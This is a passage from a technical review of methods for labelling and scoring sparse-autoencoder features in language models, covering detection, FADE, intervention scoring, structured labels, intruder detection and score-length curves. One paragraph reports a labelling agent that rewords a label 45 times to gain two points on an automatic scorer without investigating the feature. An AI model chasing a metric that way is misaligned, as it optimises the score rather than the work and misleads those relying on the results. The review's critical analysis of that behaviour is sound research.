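Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison with RAVEL, which tests whether edits to features can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, an edit should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5.

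| Dictionary | RAVEL score | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.220 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.228 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.141 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.054 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing alone can't distinguish learned features from random ones. However, measured from a baseline of 0.5, the frozen encoder achieves about two thirds of the trained dictionary's gain, while the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter. At a later layer, even the trained dictionary scored 0.512, so the test could hardly show any difference there. RAVEL also learns which combination of features to edit, so success shows that the combination works but doesn't show that each feature in it is meaningful.

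A specific, repeatable effect is better evidence that a feature isn't noise than a change of any kind. The features that promote gendered pronouns or words about reputation have such an effect, so they aren't noise, even if their labels score low. Labels based on those effects might describe the features better.

Even a feature with a consistent effect may represent more than one concept. If its direction is the sum of one direction for security and another for units of weight, amplifying it will promote words of both kinds. McCann notes the reverse problem, where one description correctly predicts the effects of several related features. To check for a mixture, researchers could ablate the feature separately on each group of passages that activates it. Ablating a feature for "security" and "oz" might change the model's predictions in both groups or in only one.

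## When is a low-scoring feature real structure with a poor label?

A low-scoring feature that recurs in several dictionaries or has a specific effect on the model's output is unlikely to be noise, so the next thing to check is its label. The label may be too broad or too narrow, or may name only one of several triggers. It may also describe the text that activates the feature when the feature's effect on the output would be much easier to describe.

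Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) checked how often the delphi pipeline makes such mistakes. They judged its labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, and 19 (38%) failed at least one of their five criteria. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs of features better defined by their outputs. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u". Three were too wordy or unclear, including one that used 89 words to list days and times.

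The 38% figure isn't the share of low-scoring features that are mislabelled, because the criteria included brevity and a label can fail them and still score well. For example, one of the seven labels that missed an output feature scored 85.5% on detection.

### Telling the failures apart

A single score can't show which of these failures occurred. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore give each label four scores:

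- **Clarity.** A language model writes passages that fit the label. Clarity is high if they activate the feature more strongly than random passages of ordinary text do.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates ordinary passages, some with strong activations and some with weak or none, by how well they fit the label. Responsiveness is high if the passages that clearly fit have stronger activations than those that don't.
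- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings. It is high if the strongest activations are all on passages that fit the label.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers amplify or reverse the feature while the model writes. Faithfulness is high if this makes the model write about what the label describes.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If AUC is the chance that a random passage from the first group activates the feature more strongly than a random passage from the second, the score is

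$$G=|\,2\,\text{AUC}-1\,|$$

Ties have to count as half a success. Puri and colleagues' published formula counts them as failures, so a label whose passages never activated the feature would score a perfect 1. Their average scores are far below 1, so their code presumably treats ties differently.

Purity is the average precision. Passages are in order of activation, and $p_j$ is the share of passages down to position $j$ that fit the label, while $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages found by then:

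$$\text{Purity}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Despite the word "precision", purity falls when the label misses some of the feature's activations, which is a failure of recall as defined earlier.

For faithfulness, $R_0$ is the share of the model's continuations that fit the label when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\;0)}{1-R_0}$$

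If the share rises from 5% to 24%, faithfulness is 0.19/0.95, or 0.2.

Puri and colleagues describe a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "she has three marathons under her belt", but was labelled just "belt". A language model asked to write passages about belts will mostly write about clothes, cars and machinery, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the activating passages all contain "belt" and few of the others do. A detection test that uses random negatives also misses the mistake.

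The figures below are invented for a case where half of the rated passages activate the feature, none of the inactive ones fits the label, and one in ten of the generated passages about belts happens to use the expression.

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Belt" (too broad) | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Covers half of the activations (too narrow) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Names one of four equal triggers | 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

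A label that is too narrow produces the same pattern of scores as a label that names only one of several triggers, so someone has to read the passages the label missed to tell them apart. The pattern for a broad label changes if its category is common, because many inactive passages then fit the label. Responsiveness and purity also fall, as they did for another feature that Puri and colleagues show.

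Puri and colleagues also used these scores to check labels that do well on simulation. They tested labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer that another team had fine-tuned on labels with high simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that high-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons missed half the activations. Puri and colleagues' own labels had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. However, they had used FADE to improve their prompts, which gave their labels an advantage on these measures.

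Larger dictionaries seem to need more precise labels. When Puri and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so the explainer has more trouble stating exactly what each feature responds to. On a different model, Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores rose from 0.70 to 0.74 as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 131,000 features. The models and dictionaries differ, but the two results are what one would expect if labels became too broad as features became more specific, since overly broad labels barely lower detection scores.

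### Labels for what a feature does

Some features need a label for their effects. Paulo and colleagues label and test such features with intervention scoring:

1. They take passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first active token.
2. An explainer sees ten of these and the next words that become more likely when the researchers amplify the feature. It writes a label, such as "numbers".
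3. On 30 other passages, the model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified.
4. A scorer reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and calculates how likely the label is to come next.

The score is the average increase in the label's log probability. If $z$ is the label, $i$ the text written with the intervention and $g$ the text written without it, then

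$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]$$

If the label "numbers" has a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.06 after the amplified text, that passage contributes log 3, or about 1.1.

A strong enough push along any direction makes a model repeat a few words, which are easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only after adjusting them to change the model's predictions by the same amount.

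At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. So some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Features from a random dictionary had no such effects, even in late layers. A high intervention score is therefore better evidence of real structure than a high detection or fuzzing score, which random dictionaries can also produce.

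But the correlation was slight, with little in the early layers or at layer 41. We also can't infer from a correlation what share of the low-scoring features this method would label better. Parkhamchuk and Payne's count of seven output features in 50 is a rough guide, although they didn't select the 50 for low scores.

A label that describes a feature's effects on the model's output can also be a poor description of its inputs. Puri and colleagues tried labels made of the ten words that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. These labels had the highest faithfulness of the methods they compared, at 0.29 against 0.21 for their usual labels, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. A feature may need separate descriptions of its inputs and its effects, and a detection test can fairly assess only the description of inputs.

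### Labels with several parts

For features with several triggers, the obvious repair is to allow the label to name more than one. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for image classifiers. They describe a neuron with a weighted list of concepts and predict its activation on image $x$ as

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is in the image. One neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Earlier methods looked only at its strongest activations and missed the dogs. This matters because strong activations account for little of what a neuron does. In the network they studied, the 15 images that activated a neuron most were responsible for only 0.26% of its effect on the predictions.

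A method that gives each neuron several concepts, 4.7 on average, predicted activations that had a correlation of 0.377 with the true ones. The best earlier method, which gives each neuron a single label, reached 0.187. The extra concepts don't account for all of the gain, because the new method also fits the whole range of activations. Some of the gain also came from using a scorer related to the model that picked the concepts. With a scorer from another model family, the correlations were 0.296 and 0.173, which is about a third less of an advantage.

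A structured label for a language model feature can name several things without being long. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace prose labels with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches any member of a category. A label can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]` describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

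These labels were about as accurate as prose labels on most measures. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two prose methods, so much of a prose label can be padding. One explainer produced 17 words for a feature that needed only the symbol "54", including a claim that the number stood for a year, a time or some other figure often linked to events.

People could use the structured labels too. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and a similar phrase that wouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the structured label as with the prose one. But these features already had accurate labels of both kinds, so the study can't show whether structure helps with features that are hard to label. For features with many unrelated triggers, the explainer often produced an incoherent list of symbols.

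### Training the explainer on activations

A feature may also get a poor label because the explainer model is weak. When Puri and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the explainer, average clarity rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and purity from 0.66 to 0.73.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer using feedback on its own labels. The explainer receives the feature's direction and suggests several labels. Another language model writes passages to fit each label, and the label's reward is the highest activation that any of its passages reaches. Training then makes the explainer more likely to produce high-reward labels than labels that sound plausible but whose passages don't activate the feature.

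On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of generated texts that activated the feature rose from 21% with Neuronpedia's default labels to 46% with labels written using this training. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote without the training reached 40%. For both layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of the improvement over the default labels could have come from a stronger explainer. For Gemma 2 27B, the training accounted for more than half of the improvement.

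He and colleagues describe a feature whose Neuronpedia label was about "coding syntax and elements related to web development". A passage written from that label didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer's label mentioned the Dart programming language and one of its core libraries, and a passage written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the previously recorded maximum of 80.6. The feature would look like noise with the first label, but its trigger was quite specific.

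However, the reward depends on the single highest activation, not on how much of the feature's activity the label covers, so a label for only one of a feature's four triggers would get the full reward. He and colleagues also leave a feature out of this stage of training if none of its candidate labels activates it strongly enough, so this stage trains the explainer only on features for which it can already produce at least one fairly good label.

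### How the best score grows with length

These repairs suggest a more general test. For each feature, researchers could find the best score that any label up to a given length can reach:

$$S^*(\ell)=\max_{|z|\le \ell} S(z)$$

Here $|z|$ is the length of label $z$. Plotting $S^*$ against $\ell$ gives a score-length curve. Length should count the label's separate parts, such as triggers and conditions, since counting characters would mostly measure padding. The true curve can't fall as $\ell$ increases, because every shorter label is still allowed, but a measured curve can, because the explainer may not find the best label.

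The shape of the curve depends on why the feature needs a long description. Suppose one feature has four equally common triggers. A label that names $k$ of them with perfect precision has a recall of $k/4$ and a correlation of about $\sqrt{k/4}$ on natural text. A second feature responds to a category that makes up 1% of all passages, but only when three further conditions hold, each of which rules out nine tenths of the remaining passages. Each condition added to the label multiplies its precision by ten and its correlation by about $\sqrt{10}$.

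| Parts in the label | Four triggers, correlation | Three conditions, correlation | Three conditions, balanced accuracy with random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.10 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.32 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first feature's correlation rises most with the early parts of its label. For the second, two thirds of the correlation comes from the last condition. An explainer that had to stop after three parts would give the second feature a low score, even though the feature follows an exact rule. The last column shows that the score has to penalise broad labels. With random negatives, balanced accuracy starts at 0.995, so the late rise is invisible.

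If a feature's score rises only when longer labels are allowed, that is good evidence that the feature needed a longer description, provided researchers take two precautions. First, they should choose the label on one set of passages and score it on another. A longer limit allows more candidate labels, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 equally good labels will appear about 0.09 better than it is. Second, they should plot score against label length for random directions too, since a long list of words can partly describe almost anything that is active on particular words.

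A flat, low curve is harder to interpret. The feature may be noise, or it may have a pattern that words don't convey. There may also be a good label that the explainer didn't find or the scorer couldn't apply.

Oikarinen and Weng's method has this ambiguity because it adds a concept only if doing so raises the correlation by more than 0.02. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, it stopped after fewer than two concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because many of the neurons were either very clear or very hard to interpret. A second concept wouldn't have helped in either case, so the two groups differ only in how high the correlation is.

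Such curves have been measured only in part so far. In a version of Oikarinen and Weng's method that fixes the number of concepts, going from four to five raised the average correlation from 0.355 to 0.377. Boggust and colleagues found that labels needed more parts in later layers, but not how each feature's score changed as they allowed more parts. An average could hide the features of most interest here, because it would barely change if only a few features' scores rose once their labels had many parts.

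### Why did the experts' labels score so badly?

Parkhamchuk and Payne's study shows how much the scorer could distort such a curve. They built an agent that investigates a feature before labelling it. The agent can write test sentences, look at weaker activations and amplify the feature to see what happens. They also asked interpretability researchers to label the same features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and scored all of them. For 27 features, the average scores were:

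| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Averaged over all three scores, the experts got 68%, the agent 82% and delphi 84%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary gives 58% for the experts, but that is the experts' detection score alone. The experts did much worse than the other two on detection and fuzzing, but were nearly level on the embedding score, which measures how similar a label is to the activating passages without using a language model to apply it.

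Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores. On this view, many SAE features mix several concepts or cover only part of one, so no short label can score well and every method reaches about the same maximum. The best scores did fall as features became less tied to a single word, averaging 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on one token and 76.7% for the five least concentrated.

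But a ceiling can't explain why the experts' labels scored so much lower than delphi's on the same features. For one feature, delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits delphi's label also fits the experts'. If the scorer had applied both correctly, the experts' label could only have lost points on inactive passages with "thus far" or "to date", which would be rare in a random sample. So most of the gap must come from how the scorer applied the label.

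Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. If a feature were noise or its label were unrelated to it, the scorer should get about half the answers right. A score well below that suggests the label contained some information but led the scorer to the wrong answers. Parkhamchuk and Payne say this label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

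Human authorship alone doesn't explain the low scores. Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 features, and the median detection score was 0.74, the same as for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. The human labels scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29. The experts in the newer study tried to cover edge cases, set exact limits and mention effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge that the scorer penalises all of these and seems to handle qualifications poorly.

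The agent's behaviour also suggests that the scorer gives higher scores to labels written in a certain style. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like delphi's. It rarely amplified features, because the findings didn't raise the score. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both delphi and the agent.

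The scorer therefore explains the experts' low scores better than feature quality does. Feature quality may still explain why even the best labels did worse on the less concentrated features, but these groups were small, and such features probably also need longer labels, which this scorer handles badly. One way to test whether the style of the experts' labels lowered their scores would be to rewrite them in delphi's style without changing what they cover, then score both versions with several different models. Much higher scores for the rewritten labels would show that style was the problem.

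### Features that better labelling may not fix

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe some of their low-scoring features as "non-literal". Features in their dictionary are either on or off. Their labelling method collects the tokens on which a feature stands out most and relies on a language model to interpret them. It doesn't use the model to read or predict activation values, because they consider language models less reliable with numbers than with words.

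A feature that responds to a word's role in the sentence could score low on this test because the words themselves might have nothing in common, but noise would score low too. A low score therefore can't show that a feature is non-literal. That claim needs separate evidence, such as the feature recurring in other dictionaries or having a specific effect on the output.

A feature can also be hard to label because of a limit on what one feature can do, especially in a small model. Just before the output, a feature with activation $a$ adds $a\,l_k$ to the model's score for each possible next token $k$, where $l_k$ is fixed. If everything else stays the same, the probabilities of two tokens $j$ and $k$ are related by

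$$\log\frac{P(j)}{P(k)}=a\,(l_j-l_k)+\text{constant}$$

This is a straight line in $a$, so it can't rise and then fall. Suppose a model has to complete "the sun was" with "high" or "low" from clues about the time of day. The ratio of "high" to "low" should rise until noon and then fall. A single feature whose activation grew with the hour couldn't produce this pattern. Two features could, if one grew all day and raised the ratio, while the other started growing at noon and lowered it twice as strongly.

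Even if a dictionary recovered both features perfectly, each would be confusing by itself. The second would look like a feature for afternoons, but the first would favour "high" even in the evening, when the sun is low. A label could explain this only by mentioning the other feature, and the usual pipelines show the explainer one feature at a time.

This limit applies mainly to one-layer models and to the last layer of larger ones, because the effects of earlier features pass through further nonlinear steps. The argument is also purely mathematical, so it shows that a correctly learned feature can be hard to interpret alone, but not how often this happens in trained models. To find out, researchers could look for low-scoring features that are regularly active together and test whether a joint label predicts their combined effect better than separate labels.

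## Can a feature be recognised from examples when no description works?

Longer labels, structured labels and stronger explainers all depend on words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning "succinctly expressible in words". They consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it and so tell the passages that activate it from those that don't. Similarly, most people recognise a friend's voice at once but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

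Under this definition, a test should give judges examples instead of a label. If judges do well with examples where scorers did badly with a label, the feature has a visible pattern that the label did not convey.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection, which they adapted from a task where people pick out the word that doesn't belong in a list. They used it on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and built each item as follows:

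1. They divide the feature's activations into ten bands by strength and pick one band at random.
2. They draw four 32-token passages from that band and mark the tokens that activate the feature.
3. They draw a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. They mark random tokens in it, as many as the active passages have on average, rounded down.
4. The judge sees the five passages as a numbered list and says which one is the intruder.

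A feature's score is the share of items the judge gets right, averaged over the bands. Guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves. On 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. If a judge who doesn't see the pattern guesses, and is right 20% of the time, then they saw the pattern in (0.65 − 0.20)/0.80, or 56%, of the items.

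Other people might do worse than Paulo and Belrose, who know SAEs well and could get used to a feature over the 10 to 20 items they usually saw for it, although they shuffled the features to limit this. A language model starts afresh on every item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored lower than the human judges, but its scores ranked the features in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85). Paulo and Belrose welcome the lower scores as a sign that the model isn't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. The test does need a capable judge, since Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% of the items right.

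In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different band of strength. When four passages came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked the odd one out 51% of the time. When four came from the weakest band and one from the strongest, it was right about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the strongly activating passage seemed most typical of the feature, so the model picked one of the weaker ones instead. Strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different, so a judge shown examples from one band may not be able to recognise the others.

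### Do low label scores hide recognisable features?

Paulo and Belrose also labelled the 56 features and compared the detection and fuzzing scores with the intruder scores. Detection scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the human intruder scores and 0.59 with Claude's. Fuzzing scores correlated more strongly, at 0.69 and 0.74. This may be partly because fuzzing and intruder detection both mark random tokens in the inactive passages, so a judge can use the same skill in both.

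They don't report how many features did well on examples but badly with labels, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. If the scores were normally distributed, about 20–25% of the features in the lowest quarter for detection, or about three out of 14, would be in the top half for intruder detection. Random error would account for some of these. The estimate is also uncertain because there are only 56 features. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.50 runs from 0.27 to 0.67.

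A feature with a low intruder score isn't necessarily noise. Suppose a feature responds equally often to four unrelated triggers. More than half the time, two of the four active passages will share a trigger and the other two will match nothing, leaving the judge three possible intruders. Averaged over all combinations, a judge who guesses among the unmatched passages would be right 46% of the time. A scorer with a label that listed all four triggers could get every item right, so a long label would work better here than examples.

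Choosing all four passages from one band of activation strength can also hide such a mixture. If chess openings always activate the feature strongly and Portuguese surnames always activate it weakly, each item will contain only one kind of passage, and the feature could score 100%.

Examples would also be little help with features that are best defined by their output, such as the one for gendered pronouns.

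High intruder-detection scores have the same weakness as detection scores with random negatives. In an item for the "don't stop" feature, four passages might contain "stop" and the intruder might be about a museum, so the judge only has to notice "stop". The judge might also identify the intruder from its marks, because its marked words are random. Chen found that marks alone can reveal the answers in fuzzing tests, but did not examine intruder detection. Researchers could check whether marks reveal the intruder by using items whose four active passages come from four different features. These passages have no common pattern, so an accuracy above 20% would mean the judge was using the marks or some other cue.

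### Measuring similarity instead of asking a judge

Paulo and Belrose's second method, example embedding scoring, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar content should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The method compares a new passage $q$ with $N$ passages that activate the feature, $e_i^+$, and $N$ that don't, $e_i^-$:

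$$D(q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q,e_i^+)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q,e_i^-)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity. If the active passages resemble one another, a new active passage should have a higher $D$ than a new inactive one. The score is the AUC, the chance that this happens for a random pair of one new active and one new inactive passage.

The embedding model has only 22 million parameters, so this takes much less compute than asking a large language model. But an embedding summarises a whole passage, while a feature may respond to a single token. "I can't stop laughing" and "the rain won't stop" both activate the "don't stop" feature but are about different things. Marking the active tokens probably doesn't help, because the embedding model is unlikely to process the marks correctly. The embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84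 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the method underestimates how interpretable features are.

The same idea works much better for images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, started from a two-choice test for the units of image networks. A person sees some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, and then decides which of two new images activates it more. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the person with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. With DreamSim in place of $\cos$, the estimated chance of choosing correctly between a strongly activating image $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$ is

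$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[D(q^+)-D(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The average of $p$ over 20 such choices is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on 767 units that people had already judged. Because of noise in the human data, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. Because the score doesn't require human judges, they could compute it for more than 70 million units in 835 models.

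So a test can, without producing any description, predict quite accurately which units people will recognise. But recognisable units aren't necessarily learned. In a network that Zimmermann and colleagues trained themselves, the average score was already well above chance before training. Heap and colleagues found a similar result for label scores on randomised language models, so scores based on examples, like those based on labels, still need to be compared with scores from an untrained network.

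### Writing new passages from examples

Tian and colleagues have a language model write new examples instead of judging existing ones. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short extracts that activate a feature, but no label for it, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it.

In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general and imprecise. They don't give figures, but the result is a direct sign that examples can convey something a label obscures.

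Tian and colleagues started their main analysis with 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. They kept a feature only if they could find 15 activating extracts in 2 million tokens, and if at least 90% of these still activated it when cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. Only 2,061 passed. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with a label-based score. Some features had high sensitivity but low label scores, and most of these looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automatic label test. If they are right, these features can be described in words and the test misjudged them.

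However, the filter removed many of the features most likely to be hard to put into words. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it favours common features and simple ones that don't depend on a longer context. The finding that the low-scoring features mostly looked interpretable therefore can't be extended to the 79% of features that the filter excluded. Of the features that remained, 1,347 (65%) had label scores of at least 0.9, which leaves few low-scoring ones to study. With so many scores near the top, even two closely related measures might have a low correlation.

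The test also doesn't measure whether the examples convey everything the feature responds to. For the feature with four triggers, GPT-4.1-mini could write ten texts about chess openings and get a perfect score. Tian and colleagues checked for copying and found that the new texts shared long word sequences with the extracts slightly less often than the extracts did with one another.

Low sensitivity is harder to explain. Of the 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 were active on no more than half of their new texts. People rated 62 texts that did not activate features like these, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples. The rate was 83% for texts that did activate the features, so GPT-4.1-mini had evidently written good imitations. The features may have gaps, as when a feature for mathematics stays inactive because a more specific one for algebra is active. Or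 they may depend on a finer distinction that GPT-4.1-mini did not reproduce and the raters did not notice.

### Comparing examples with descriptions directly

The clearest way to find out whether examples convey more than words is to test both on the same items. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, did this with groups of photographs instead of features. The groups came from SeLa and MoCo, two methods that learn from images without human labels. Participants chose which of two new images belonged to a group. Some saw ten examples from the group, and others saw only a short description written by a person or a captioning system.

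Laina and colleagues sorted the groups by how closely each matched a single category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of correct choices for the ImageNet categories and for the two bands of groups that matched ImageNet least well. Guessing would give 50%.

| Groups | Examples | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 99.0% | 95.6% (category name) | not tested |
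| SeLa, poorest match | 71.8% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa, next band | 94.2% | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| MoCo, poorest match | 89.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo, next band | 93.8% | 95.0% | 90.7% |

In every higher band, participants did as well with human descriptions as with examples, or less than three percentage points worse. Even for the ImageNet categories, which have established names, participants did 3.4 points worse when they saw the name instead of examples. A gap of a few points is therefore not evidence that there are no words for a concept.

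The MoCo groups with the poorest match are the best candidates for patterns that people can see but not describe, since accuracy fell by 11.5 points when a human description replaced the examples. But the captioning system's descriptions recovered nearly half of that loss, so at least that much of it was due to how people had worded their descriptions. Better wording might have recovered more.

For the SeLa groups with the poorest match, descriptions worked much better than examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a description such as "low quality photo" can make a pattern clear when a few images don't. People looking at ten blurred photographs of different things will probably compare the things and miss the blur. A test that uses only examples could therefore make a group with a simple description look like noise.

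Laina and colleagues also repeated the test with examples but took the wrong image from the most similar other group. Accuracy dropped to 55–75%. People had mostly learned a group's general theme from the examples and not its boundaries, much as a judge might learn about "stop" but not "don't stop" from an intruder test.

### Do judges silently name the pattern?

A judge in an intruder test may think "these are all about cooking" and then look for the passage that isn't. The judge has in effect written a label and applied it, even though the test doesn't require one. If judges usually work this way, features that are easy to name still have an advantage when the test provides no label.

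Experiments on people make this likely. Zettersten and Lupyan's participants sorted circles more accurately when the colours were easy to name, although the task didn't require them to name anything. They still did much better than chance with the hard-to-name colours. If intruder detection works similarly, a feature we have no words for should score lower than an equally regular feature with a familiar name, but could still score above chance.

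The closest evidence on models comes from Jedryszek and Crook (2026), whose *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* applied intruder detection to a model that predicts protein structures. The passages are stretches of protein, and the marked items are amino acids, the units that make up a protein. As a check, they included 20 features with known answers, each tied to one amino acid. On these features, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder in 17% of trials when limited to 16 tokens of output, slightly below chance, and in 97% when allowed 512.

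Perhaps the judge had to write down what the passages had in common before it could identify the odd one out, or 16 tokens may have been too few for it to reach an answer. Counting how many of the short replies contained a valid choice would help to separate these explanations. Comparing easily named features with hard-to-name ones would be more informative, because if the judge relies on written names, extra room to write should help most with the easily named features. Even then, a short reply doesn't guarantee that the judge worked without a name, since a model might use one internally without writing it.

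Jedryszek and Crook also found that their judge, Claude, relied heavily on an obvious pattern, namely which amino acids were marked. A simple rule that compared only this scored 36.3% over 5,640 trials, slightly better than Claude's 34.3%. Claude scored at least 50% on 17 of the 141 features, and the rule did so on 16 of the same 17. This may be partly because the prompt told Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids.

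Such a judge can miss a concept that has a short name familiar to biologists. One feature scored 42%, below the 50% that Jedryszek and Crook required for a pass. Yet when it was active on the amino acids histidine and cysteine, these were at known zinc-binding sites at least six times as often as histidine and cysteine are in general. The examples were probably hard to use because they shared the surroundings of the amino acids, while the judge concentrated on the amino acids themselves.

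Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders that match the active passages in amino acid identity. The equivalent for the "don't stop" feature would be an intruder that contains "bus stop". A judge who had silently named the pattern "stop" would then have no reason to choose the intruder over the other passages. Judges can still name the pattern when intruders are matched, but they can't succeed with a name that is too broad.

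Automatic similarity measures may also favour concepts that are easy to name, even though they don't produce descriptions. Zimmermann and colleagues' score uses DreamSim, which is built from image networks whose training included methods that match images with captions. The score could therefore favour images that people describe in similar words. Its close agreement with human judges doesn't rule out this bias, because the judges may have been naming the patterns too.

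Silent naming also limits what we can conclude from a high score. If a judge solves the items by finding a good name, the feature can be described and was only mislabelled. But the judge may instead use different names for different items, such as "chess" for one and "surnames" for another, none of which describes the whole feature.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask a successful judge to write down the pattern, then give only that description to a new judge. The new judge should get fresh items, including matched intruders, and a third judge should solve the same items from examples. If the description works as well as the examples, the feature can be described in words. If it does clearly worse, researchers should repeat the experiment with other writers and longer descriptions, as in a score-length curve, because Laina and colleagues' results show how much of a gap poor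 wording can cause. A remaining gap would be much better evidence that the feature can't be described than a low label score or a high intruder score alone.

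## Do models hold concepts that people have no words for?

No published study seems to have run that experiment on the features of a language model. The evidence that models hold concepts that people have no words for comes mostly from research on invented words, chess and written descriptions of a model's internal state. The conclusions it supports depend on what "no words" means.

### Four meanings of "no words"

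Someone who says that people have no words for a concept could be making any of these claims:

1. **No single word exists.** English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, gloss as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. The "don't stop" feature has no name either, but a few words describe it exactly.
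2. **No short phrase exists.** A feature may respond to a familiar category only when three further conditions hold. Describing it takes a sentence or two.
3. **Only a very long description works.** Suppose a feature is active on 400 surnames that have nothing else in common. The full list describes it perfectly, and nothing much shorter would.
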